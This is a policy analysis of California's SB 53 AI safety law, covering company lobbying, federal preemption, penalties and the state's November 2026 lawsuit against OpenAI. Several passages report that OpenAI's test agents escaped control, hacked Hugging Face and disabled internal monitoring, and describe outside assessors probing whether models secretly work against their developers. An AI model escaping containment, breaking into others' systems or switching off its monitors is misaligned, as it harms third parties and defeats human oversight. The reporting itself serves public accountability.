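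By 18 November OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a different mix of protections at each stage. During research, when staff know least about how a model behaves, OpenAI relies on sandboxes and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access. Once employees start using the model for practical work, its alignment and the limits on what it can do matter more. OpenAI says its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear whether the group sees every decision.

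OpenAI described all these changes in blog posts, and none of them is in the May text of its California framework. But OpenAI committed in the framework to keep it "up to date with OpenAI's policies and procedures", at least as they relate to the Act. The Attorney General could argue that a new safety review before internal deployment is such a procedure and that OpenAI had to add it to the framework. OpenAI also promised to assess the framework at least every 12 months from the date the Act took effect, so the first assessment is due around the end of 2026.

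Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says that OpenAI had by then dissolved its Preparedness team and given its duties to other groups. This is weak evidence, but if the entry is right, the California framework may need another correction, because it lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it.

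### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
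- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

This gives outsiders a view of training that they didn't have before. METR and Redwood had reviewed only one week of the summer's events, and only after the attack. But OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

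OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can also ask to speak to more people. But Apollo has said that its assessors must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. An employee with a serious concern would therefore have good reason not to contact them. The employee would also be taking a legal risk, because SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to outside assessors.

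The programme is also easy to end. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, which nobody can enforce, and the California framework still says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

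## What have companies asked lawmakers to do?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI tried to persuade Newsom to accept other governments' schemes in place of California's own. That September, legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 to meet opponents' objections. A year later, OpenAI was supporting a new California law on AI auditors and asking the state to make SB 53 stricter.

### Anthropic's endorsement

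Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, five days before the final vote. It preferred federal rules but argued that AI was advancing too fast to wait for Washington to agree on any. It also preferred SB 53's focus on disclosure over the technical requirements in SB 1047.

Anthropic's best argument was that if every large developer has to publish its test results, none of them gains a competitive advantage by withholding them. Testing a model and publishing the results takes time, and the results may be embarrassing. A company that skips this can release sooner, which gives its rivals a reason to skip it too. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener similarly described the bill as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field.

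Anthropic gave up fairly little by endorsing the bill, since it said it already did what the bill required. It also asked for developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and for regulators to be able to update the rules. Legislators added neither provision, and three days before the endorsement they had removed the Attorney General's power to update the definitions.

### OpenAI's alternative

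OpenAI, Google and Meta appear on neither the list of supporters nor the list of opponents that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in September 2025. But in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to treat a frontier developer as compliant with California's rules if it signed a parallel scheme, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. One such agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

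Lehane argued that California was about to duplicate requirements that existed elsewhere. He also thought a state couldn't do the most important safety work, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He said Chinese companies would probably ignore state law, leaving the burden on their American competitors. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) added that about 1,000 state AI bills were in progress that year, and that small companies often couldn't absorb the cost of complying. It compared the danger to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which made housing much harder to build because few people had understood its wider effects.

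The point about expertise is good, but it is mainly an argument against state testing, which SB 53 doesn't require. The duplication also seems manageable, since OpenAI later wrote one document to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's Code. The proposal also had a large gap. Lehane's wording would apparently have excused a company from publishing a framework or reporting incidents to California even if it had only agreed to let CAISI test its models for help with biological weapons.

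The clause in the enacted law closest to OpenAI's request lets Cal OES accept a federal rule on incident reporting. It is much narrower than what OpenAI wanted because it covers only incident reporting, leaves out European rules, and requires a developer to meet the federal standard rather than just sign up to it. The committee thought the clause might help lead to a national reporting standard.

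### Trade groups and investors

Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wrote to legislators jointly with the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. The two companies may not have agreed with every objection in the letter. The three groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, while the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it outright. Opponents made their case mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

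The joint letter's strongest objection was that Cal OES would become an obvious target for spies and criminals, because it would hold summaries of the risks from several companies' unreleased models. The Act tells the agency to restrict and protect the summaries, but they could still be stolen. The groups also wanted companies to be able to redact sensitive material without justifying each redaction. This request is less persuasive, because a company needn't give a justification that would reveal what it is protecting.

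They also objected that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it. A 60-day period would be reasonable for a missing email address on a transparency report. But it would undermine the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, because a company could stay silent, wait for the state to find out, and then have another 60 days to report. The bill already dealt with small errors by making the size of the penalty depend on how serious the violation is.

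The groups argued that existing law protected whistleblowers well enough and that people would disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". The second argument has some merit, because researchers do disagree about which experiments are dangerous. But existing law mostly doesn't protect whistleblowers who report dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

The companies and their allies also disagreed about whether to exempt small developers. OpenAI wanted California to spare them, while the trade groups complained that the revenue threshold exempted small developers of dangerous models. Anthropic defended the exemption, saying smaller companies were less likely to build powerful models, and called the compute threshold an acceptable starting point that might miss some of those models.

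The most common complaint was that states would pass conflicting rules. New York's RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's signature at the time, required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allowed 15 days. These deadlines don't truly conflict, because a company can meet both by reporting everything within 72 hours. Different definitions cause more trouble. If an escaped agent counts as an incident in one state but not in another, lawyers have to analyse the same event twice, and each new state law adds to the work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told Transformer that some of the opponents would never be happy.

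According to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that many state AI bills risk violating the Commerce Clause, which limits how far a state can burden business in other states. A developer usually releases the same model across the whole country, so California's rules affect what people in Texas can use. The argument is serious, but SB 53 treats developers from California and elsewhere alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court also rejected a Commerce Clause challenge to California's rules on pork, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

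### What the objections changed

The Assembly committee says legislators narrowed the bill to "address opposition concerns", but doesn't say who asked for which change. The table lists the main complaints alongside the amendments that address them.

| Complaint | What legislators changed | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure would expose secrets | Assessments of internal use became confidential, and companies could publish less detail | Companies must explain redactions and send summaries to Cal OES |
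| Small companies couldn't bear the cost | The revenue floor rose from $100 million to $500 million | Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts |
| Penalties would punish honest mistakes | The top fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and reasonable statements made in good faith became exempt | No period for correcting violations |
| Reports would cover hypothetical harm | Some incidents count only if they cause actual harm | Deception of the developer can count without any harm |
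| Companies would face conflicting rules | SB 53 overrides city and county rules on the same subject | No credit for signing the EU's Code |
| The whistleblower rules weren't needed | Contractors lost protection | Safety staff have their own protections |

Winshell (2025) concluded in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law. The amendments support that conclusion, although they don't show which company was responsible. The three trade groups asked for further changes in their letter about the 5 September version, but the enacted law doesn't include those changes.

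### OpenAI's requests in 2026

OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI then supported stricter laws in New York and Illinois. On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the company asked California to toughen SB 53.

OpenAI made two requests in a LinkedIn post, which Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes. The first was that developers should have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The second was for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. (Engadget says OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill it fought that year was SB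 1047.)

In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) described another request OpenAI had made in California. Developers would have to promptly notify another organisation in writing if a model, during development or testing, got past that organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information.

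These requests closely match the attack on Hugging Face but not some of the year's other incidents. OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face once it discovered that its agents were responsible. It probably wouldn't have had to notify anyone about the German wiki, where agents apparently just posted on a site that anyone could edit. It also wouldn't have had to give notice when agents switched off its own monitoring, because there was no outside victim, although the second request is aimed at that kind of behaviour. The notice would go to the victim, not to Cal OES or the public. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for more on 3 August, when he called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

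On 9 September, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI endorsed four other California bills, none of them an amendment to SB 53. One, SB 813, sets up a way for the state to recognise independent verification organizations, and another, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors. Anthropic also backed these two. The Legislature had already passed both, and Newsom signed them the day OpenAI endorsed them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Lehane said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

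### Matching state laws

OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", though Calvin said it sounded to him like "normal federalism". Lehane (2026) explains in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that California set the basic disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent audits. As more states pass similar laws, companies face something close to a single national standard, which Congress can then write into federal law.

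Lehane published that account on 15 July. He listed three essential elements for state laws: a public safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that adding much more would lead to "policy creep", and said states shouldn't manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems that week. Five weeks later, it asked California to require monitoring during training, which wasn't on Lehane's list.

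This strategy has a weakness, because state laws will keep matching only if states stop changing them, and each new incident gives some state a reason to go further. Lehane acknowledged this in September, writing that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". In practice, a company that operates nationwide has to meet the strictest state rule on each point, so the national standard could keep rising without Congress. If Congress then replaced the state laws with a federal one, the standard would stay at the level Congress set until it acted again.

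### Why did OpenAI change its position?

OpenAI attributes the change to its models becoming more dangerous. The requests of August and September fit this explanation well, because they address what went wrong in July, and the company also made a real sacrifice by slowing some of its own work. But this doesn't explain the whole change, because OpenAI was already praising SB 53 as the start of a national standard by 15 July, before it had connected its agents to the attack. SB 53 was law by then and other states were copying it, so OpenAI may have thought it more useful to help shape those laws than to resist them.

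Another explanation is that strict rules protect OpenAI from competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, said the requirements would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat" around established ones. He also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI made much the same point about smaller companies when it argued against state rules in 2025.

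The argument that regulation protects large AI companies from competition is weak for most start-ups, because SB 53 doesn't cover a company that never trains a model above 10^26 operations. It is stronger for rivals that are covered. OpenAI announced wider monitoring of its own training three days before it asked California to require monitoring from everyone. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computation needed for the model use it covers, so a competitor that didn't monitor could do the same work with about 17% less computation. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to want a common rule, but Anthropic gave the same reason in 2025, and a rule can be good even if it helps the company that proposes it.

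Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the request could also help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it favours safe development, and Reuters notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web quotes a more cynical view from the journalist Pranav Dixit, who thought OpenAI could boast about how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

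The incidents probably explain what OpenAI asked for in August and why it asked then. Its earlier change looks more like adapting to laws it had failed to prevent. A better test of its commitment would be whether it supports a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, or one it doesn't already follow. Mandatory independent audits might be such a rule. OpenAI supports them but would prefer that the federal government require them.

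### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The ban would have left SB 53 with little effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump tried another way to limit state AI laws on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. In his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge these laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. He told his advisers to draft a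 bill that would override conflicting state AI laws more broadly.

The order doesn't repeal SB 53, because a president can't cancel a state law. The task force could ask a court to strike down all or part of the Act, perhaps under the Commerce Clause or on the ground that forced disclosure violates companies' freedom of speech. The free speech claim could do more damage because SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties. An FCC standard would threaten the same duties but probably not the whistleblower rules, and companies or states might dispute whether the FCC, which regulates communications, has any authority over AI models.

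An act of Congress would be a much firmer basis for overriding the state. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it, so the effect would depend on how Congress worded the law. If Congress set only a minimum standard, California could keep its stricter rules. If it replaced state rules on frontier safety but left employment law alone, the requirements for frameworks and incident reports could end while the whistleblower protections remained. In July 2026 OpenAI's Lehane called a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan a productive step, and said he hoped for "a single national frontier safety regime". That wording suggests OpenAI would accept federal rules that replaced SB 53, at least if they contained similar duties.

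Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. The Next Web quotes him as saying that companies can't "complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails".

Congress had not enacted a federal framework as of 9 September 2026, according to Reuters, and SB 53 remained in force in November. In August, Lehane said he expected a national law in early 2027, when a new Congress convenes. By September, he was urging the sitting Congress to act before it adjourned in December.

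### Money for elections

Companies and investors have also put money into elections that could decide who writes these laws. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours one national framework over separate state laws. Meta announced its own fund that month to support California candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules.

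This spending is separate from lobbying on the bill, and none of it can be linked to a particular amendment. It could matter more for SB 53's future, since any change to the Act's definitions needs a vote in the Legislature and a federal override needs one in Congress. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was encouraging states to pass safety laws, although Brockman, its president, had helped fund Leading the Future's campaign to replace such laws with a national one.

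## How is the law enforced?

SB 53's main sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and only large frontier developers are subject to it. No court appears to have imposed the penalty yet. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its runaway agents, the state based the case on two much older laws.

### The penalty clause

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives the text of the clause. A large frontier developer is liable if it:

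- fails to publish or send a "compliant document" that the Act requires, such as a framework, a transparency report or a summary for Cal OES;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the Act forbids;
- fails to report an incident as the Act requires;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

A company can't avoid the penalty by publishing an empty document, because the document must be "compliant". A company whose framework covers only nine of the ten required topics can still owe the penalty.

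The penalty clause doesn't cover some of the Act's duties, such as reviewing the framework every year and keeping the full text of a redacted report for five years. Neglecting these duties isn't a failure to publish. The Attorney General could penalise a skipped review only if the company had promised one in its framework, as OpenAI does. A company therefore takes on more legal risk when it copies the Act's duties into its framework. The clause also doesn't cover the whistleblower rules, but employees can enforce those in court themselves, as Regulatory Oversight notes.

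Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so enforcement depends on that office's priorities and on what it finds out. An early version of the bill would have had the Attorney General run the incident reporting system, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Under the final text, the reports go to Cal OES, which may pass them on but doesn't have to. Outsiders can't help much with unreported incidents, because the reports are exempt from the public records law, according to the bill summary on CalMatters.

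### How much could a company owe?

The penalty must depend on how severe the violation is, but the Act lists no factors for judging severity and doesn't define what counts as one violation. A company that publishes its framework 100 days late would owe at most $1 million if the whole delay is one violation, but up to $100 million if each day is a separate violation.

A court would probably treat a late document as one violation of SB 53, because the Legislature left out the daily penalties it included in a neighbouring chapter of the same code. That chapter requires companies to help people identify AI-generated content. Under *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*, the penalty is $5,000 per violation and each day is a new violation, so a company reaches $1 million in penalties after 200 days. City attorneys and county counsel can also sue under that chapter.

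Violations are easier to count when they are separate acts. Three unreported incidents look like three violations. A company that released a model without a test promised in its framework, and then claimed in its transparency report to have run it, might owe $2 million for two violations in one launch. The count is less clear if a company breaks the same promise in 40 training runs. The Attorney General could argue for 40 violations, and the company could argue for one because it made a single bad decision.

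The penalties are small compared with the companies' revenue and the investment in their industry. The maximum for one violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in that amount in about 26 minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

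SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have tied the penalty to the cost of training. For a model that took $1 billion of computation to train, the penalty for a first offence could have been $100 million.

A company that cared only about the fine might therefore choose to break its framework. Suppose a promised safety test would delay a launch by two weeks. If the delay reduced revenue by 1% over those weeks, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose about $7.7 million, far more than the maximum penalty for skipping the test. But a lawsuit would also expose the company's internal documents and damage its reputation, perhaps just before it went public. The Act probably relies more on those consequences than on the penalty.

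### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had broken the law. It said that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions. According to Fortune, OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The framework called for these safeguards at that risk level.

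OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required these safeguards only for a model with both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

It isn't obvious who should benefit from that ambiguity. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also tend to be cautious about penalising someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would help it. A safety framework is a bit like both a contract and a rule, because the company writes it alone but can be fined for breaking it. Reading the ambiguity against the company seems better here, because companies would have even more reason to write vaguely if they benefited from every ambiguity in their own frameworks.

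OpenAI's good faith wouldn't necessarily protect it. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework. A company that honestly misread its own framework could still be in violation, though a court would presumably set a lower penalty. Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, the Attorney General could have challenged its view that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but most of the evidence would have come from OpenAI's own tests.

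No official finding on the allegation appears to have been made public. The Midas Project can't itself sue for the penalty, and the state may have only until early February 2027 to do so. California generally allows one year to sue for a statutory penalty that goes to the state, and SB 53's penalty clause sets no other limit. The February date assumes that this general rule applies and that the year began with the model's release.

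Watchdog groups matter because the Attorney General has few other ways to learn of a breach, but their work can expose them to burdensome legal demands. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project and Encode, which helped draft SB 53, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI asked The Midas Project for all its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, suspected that OpenAI might want to overwhelm it with paperwork. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors. Asking who funded a critic was fair, but demanding all its communications with journalists and lawmakers went well beyond that.

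### From investigation to lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face in September 2026. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a trade news item relaying a Politico report, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He also said he was watching whether the industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. SB 53 isn't among the laws listed, though the list may be incomplete.

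On 30 September Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information. He announced it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement covers incidents from OpenAI's operations generally, and Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* also describes a broader probe of cybersecurity risks. SB 53 doesn't give the Attorney General a special power to demand a company's records, so he had to rely on his general investigative powers.

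He sued 47 days later, in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the case. It is the first any state has brought over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. The state can also add up to 100 defendants it hasn't yet named.

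### What the state alleges

The complaint alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled people about the danger. OpenAI hasn't admitted either allegation, and no court has tested the evidence.

In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes its models' safeguards during training and experiments, and that it then tested models it knew to be dangerous in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment". The Attorney General calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

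On honesty, the state says that OpenAI assured the public that it tested these models under strict control and constant oversight, and alleges that it failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Either OpenAI's staff understood the earlier warnings and kept testing anyway, or they didn't understand them, which would make the claim of constant oversight look weak.

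According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief and harmless, but the state says it can't tell because OpenAI refused to give it details of all of them.

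According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the state as accusing OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. If that is true, it may help explain why Bonta's office publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

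### Does the lawsuit rely on SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. Neither the title page nor the complaint's first nine paragraphs cite SB 53, and news reports describe only claims under those two laws.

When Bonta's office has wanted to sue under a more specific law, it has named that law on the complaint's title page. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2025), against the streaming service Sling TV, cites the state's privacy law alongside the Unfair Competition Law. The state therefore probably isn't seeking SB 53's penalty in this case.

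The case could still rely on SB 53, because California courts have long allowed the state to use a breach of almost any other law as the "unlawful" practice in an unfair competition case. The title page and opening paragraphs don't rule this out, since the detailed claims could cite SB 53 even if the title page doesn't.

Two of the allegations would fit SB 53 well. Breaking an internal policy violates the Act if the policy is in the company's frontier AI framework. A misleading public statement about safeguards violates it if the statement is material and concerns catastrophic risk. The state would also have to identify the right company. OpenAI's framework names a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for compliance, and that subsidiary isn't one of the two defendants.

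The state might use the same method against smaller frontier developers, which SB 53's penalty clause does not cover. If one of them failed to report an incident, the state could call that an unlawful business practice and sue for up to $2,500. The developer would reply that the Legislature had deliberately exempted it from fines.

### What the older laws offer

| | SB 53's penalty clause | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
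|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | A breach of one of the listed duties | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Unreasonable harm to a community or a considerable number of people |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the return of money or profits gained through the violations | The cost of removing the hazard |
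| Court orders | None mentioned | An injunction | Abatement, an order to end the nuisance |

The most important difference is the power to get a court order. A company can pay a fine and keep testing in the same way, but if a judge orders it to monitor every agent that could reach the internet, violating that order is contempt of court. Reuters reports that Bonta wants an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. A judge would have to turn "safely" into specific instructions, which is hard when there is no agreed standard. The judge could start with the safeguards OpenAI announced after the attack and make them compulsory.

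In some respects, the state also has to prove less under the older laws. A practice is fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, so an honest belief in a false statement isn't a defence, although it can be under SB 53. A practice can also be unfair without breaking any other law, which makes it easier for the state to act against careless testing that injured nobody. SB 53 largely leaves testing to each company's framework.

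Money seems at first to be a weaker reason for choosing them. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be at most $200,000 for each defendant, or $400,000 in total, which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If all 80 had been critical safety incidents that OpenAI failed to report, SB 53 would have allowed up to $80 million, but most of the known incidents probably didn't have to be reported.

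The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, under this law and a related one on false advertising. The courts had counted roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. OpenAI's blog posts about safety reach a lot of people, though it would be harder to show that they were selling a product. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. (NPR says the state is asking for damages, but the complaint's title asks only for abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief".)

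Nuisance claims can be expensive too. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California case about lead paint, mostly to remove the paint from homes. An escaped agent leaves nothing as obvious to clean up, so abating the nuisance would probably mean changing how OpenAI tests its models.

The nuisance claim looks like the harder one to win. IBTimes UK reports that the state weighs the potential harm from unsafe testing against its social value, and Reuters reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of disrupting Californians' use of their property. OpenAI can answer that the best-documented attack hit a single company and that other reported targets were in Australia and Germany. The state's best reply is that anyone with a computer on the internet faced the same danger, whether or not an agent targeted it. A court would then have to decide whether that risk is enough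 to count as a nuisance without widespread damage.

### What the choice of laws shows

Bonta's choice doesn't show that SB 53 failed to cover the attack, that OpenAI complied with its framework, or that it reported everything it should have. He may have wanted an injunction, or wanted evidence from the lawsuit before making further claims. He could still add a claim under SB 53.

However, the choice is consistent with the view that the Act was too narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers this a mistake. If the Act had clearly required OpenAI to report dozens of escapes, the state would have had a much simpler case, with a far larger penalty per violation.

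A win for the state could also lead to an order that OpenAI test its models safely. That would set a minimum level of safety for the company, which SB 53 doesn't do. OpenAI could object that the Legislature chose transparency over safety standards, and that a judge shouldn't reverse that decision. This argument probably wouldn't defeat the state's claim, because California courts generally protect a business from an unfair competition claim only if another law permits the conduct or bars the claim. SB 53 doesn't permit a company to let its agents break into other people's computers. But a judge might still keep the order narrow because of the argument.

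### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem every major AI lab had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents.

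The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI's methods were normal for the industry, a court might find it harder to call them unfair. But common practice can still be careless, and it wouldn't excuse a misleading statement. Bonta's office has also said that it is monitoring other AI companies' compliance with California law, so other companies may be sued too.

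OpenAI's new safeguards help it more against an injunction than against penalties for what has already happened, because it can argue that it has fixed the problem. The state can respond that the escape of 20 September happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. It can also cite, as the complaint does, OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents could disable monitoring, and the company's research published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

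Other states may act before the result is known. Reuters reports that several attorneys general are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models, and eight states sued the company in October over harm to ChatGPT users. Most states have no equivalent of SB 53, but all have consumer protection laws, so a win for California would give them an example to follow.

No ruling or formal answer from OpenAI had appeared publicly by 22 November 2026. That day Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's answer is unlikely to be due before mid-December. OpenAI could instead ask the judge to dismiss one or both claims, arguing that its alleged conduct would not break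 the law even if every allegation were true.

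## How might California change these duties?

SB 53's duties hadn't changed by 2 December 2026, but the state was preparing to add to them. In September, Newsom signed two laws that let California vet outside assessors of AI systems, though neither law requires developers to hire one. In November, a state report went much further, recommending changes that included common safety standards and a power to order a model shut down. These recommendations aren't binding unless the Legislature acts on them.

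### Two new laws on auditors

SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements, selection criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing these organisations. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An organisation can charge those companies a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result of the assessment.

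The rule on fees still leaves a subtler conflict of interest. An organisation that charges a developer $2 million is paid the same whatever it finds, but it may still hope the developer will hire it again next year.

The law expressly says that developers don't have to use these organisations, and the California State Senate page of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework". Under an early version, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final text, an audit that followed a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so a developer gains much less by paying for one.

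The state won't learn much from the assessments either. Each organisation must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and any changes in its funding, but the report doesn't have to include what the organisation found at any company.

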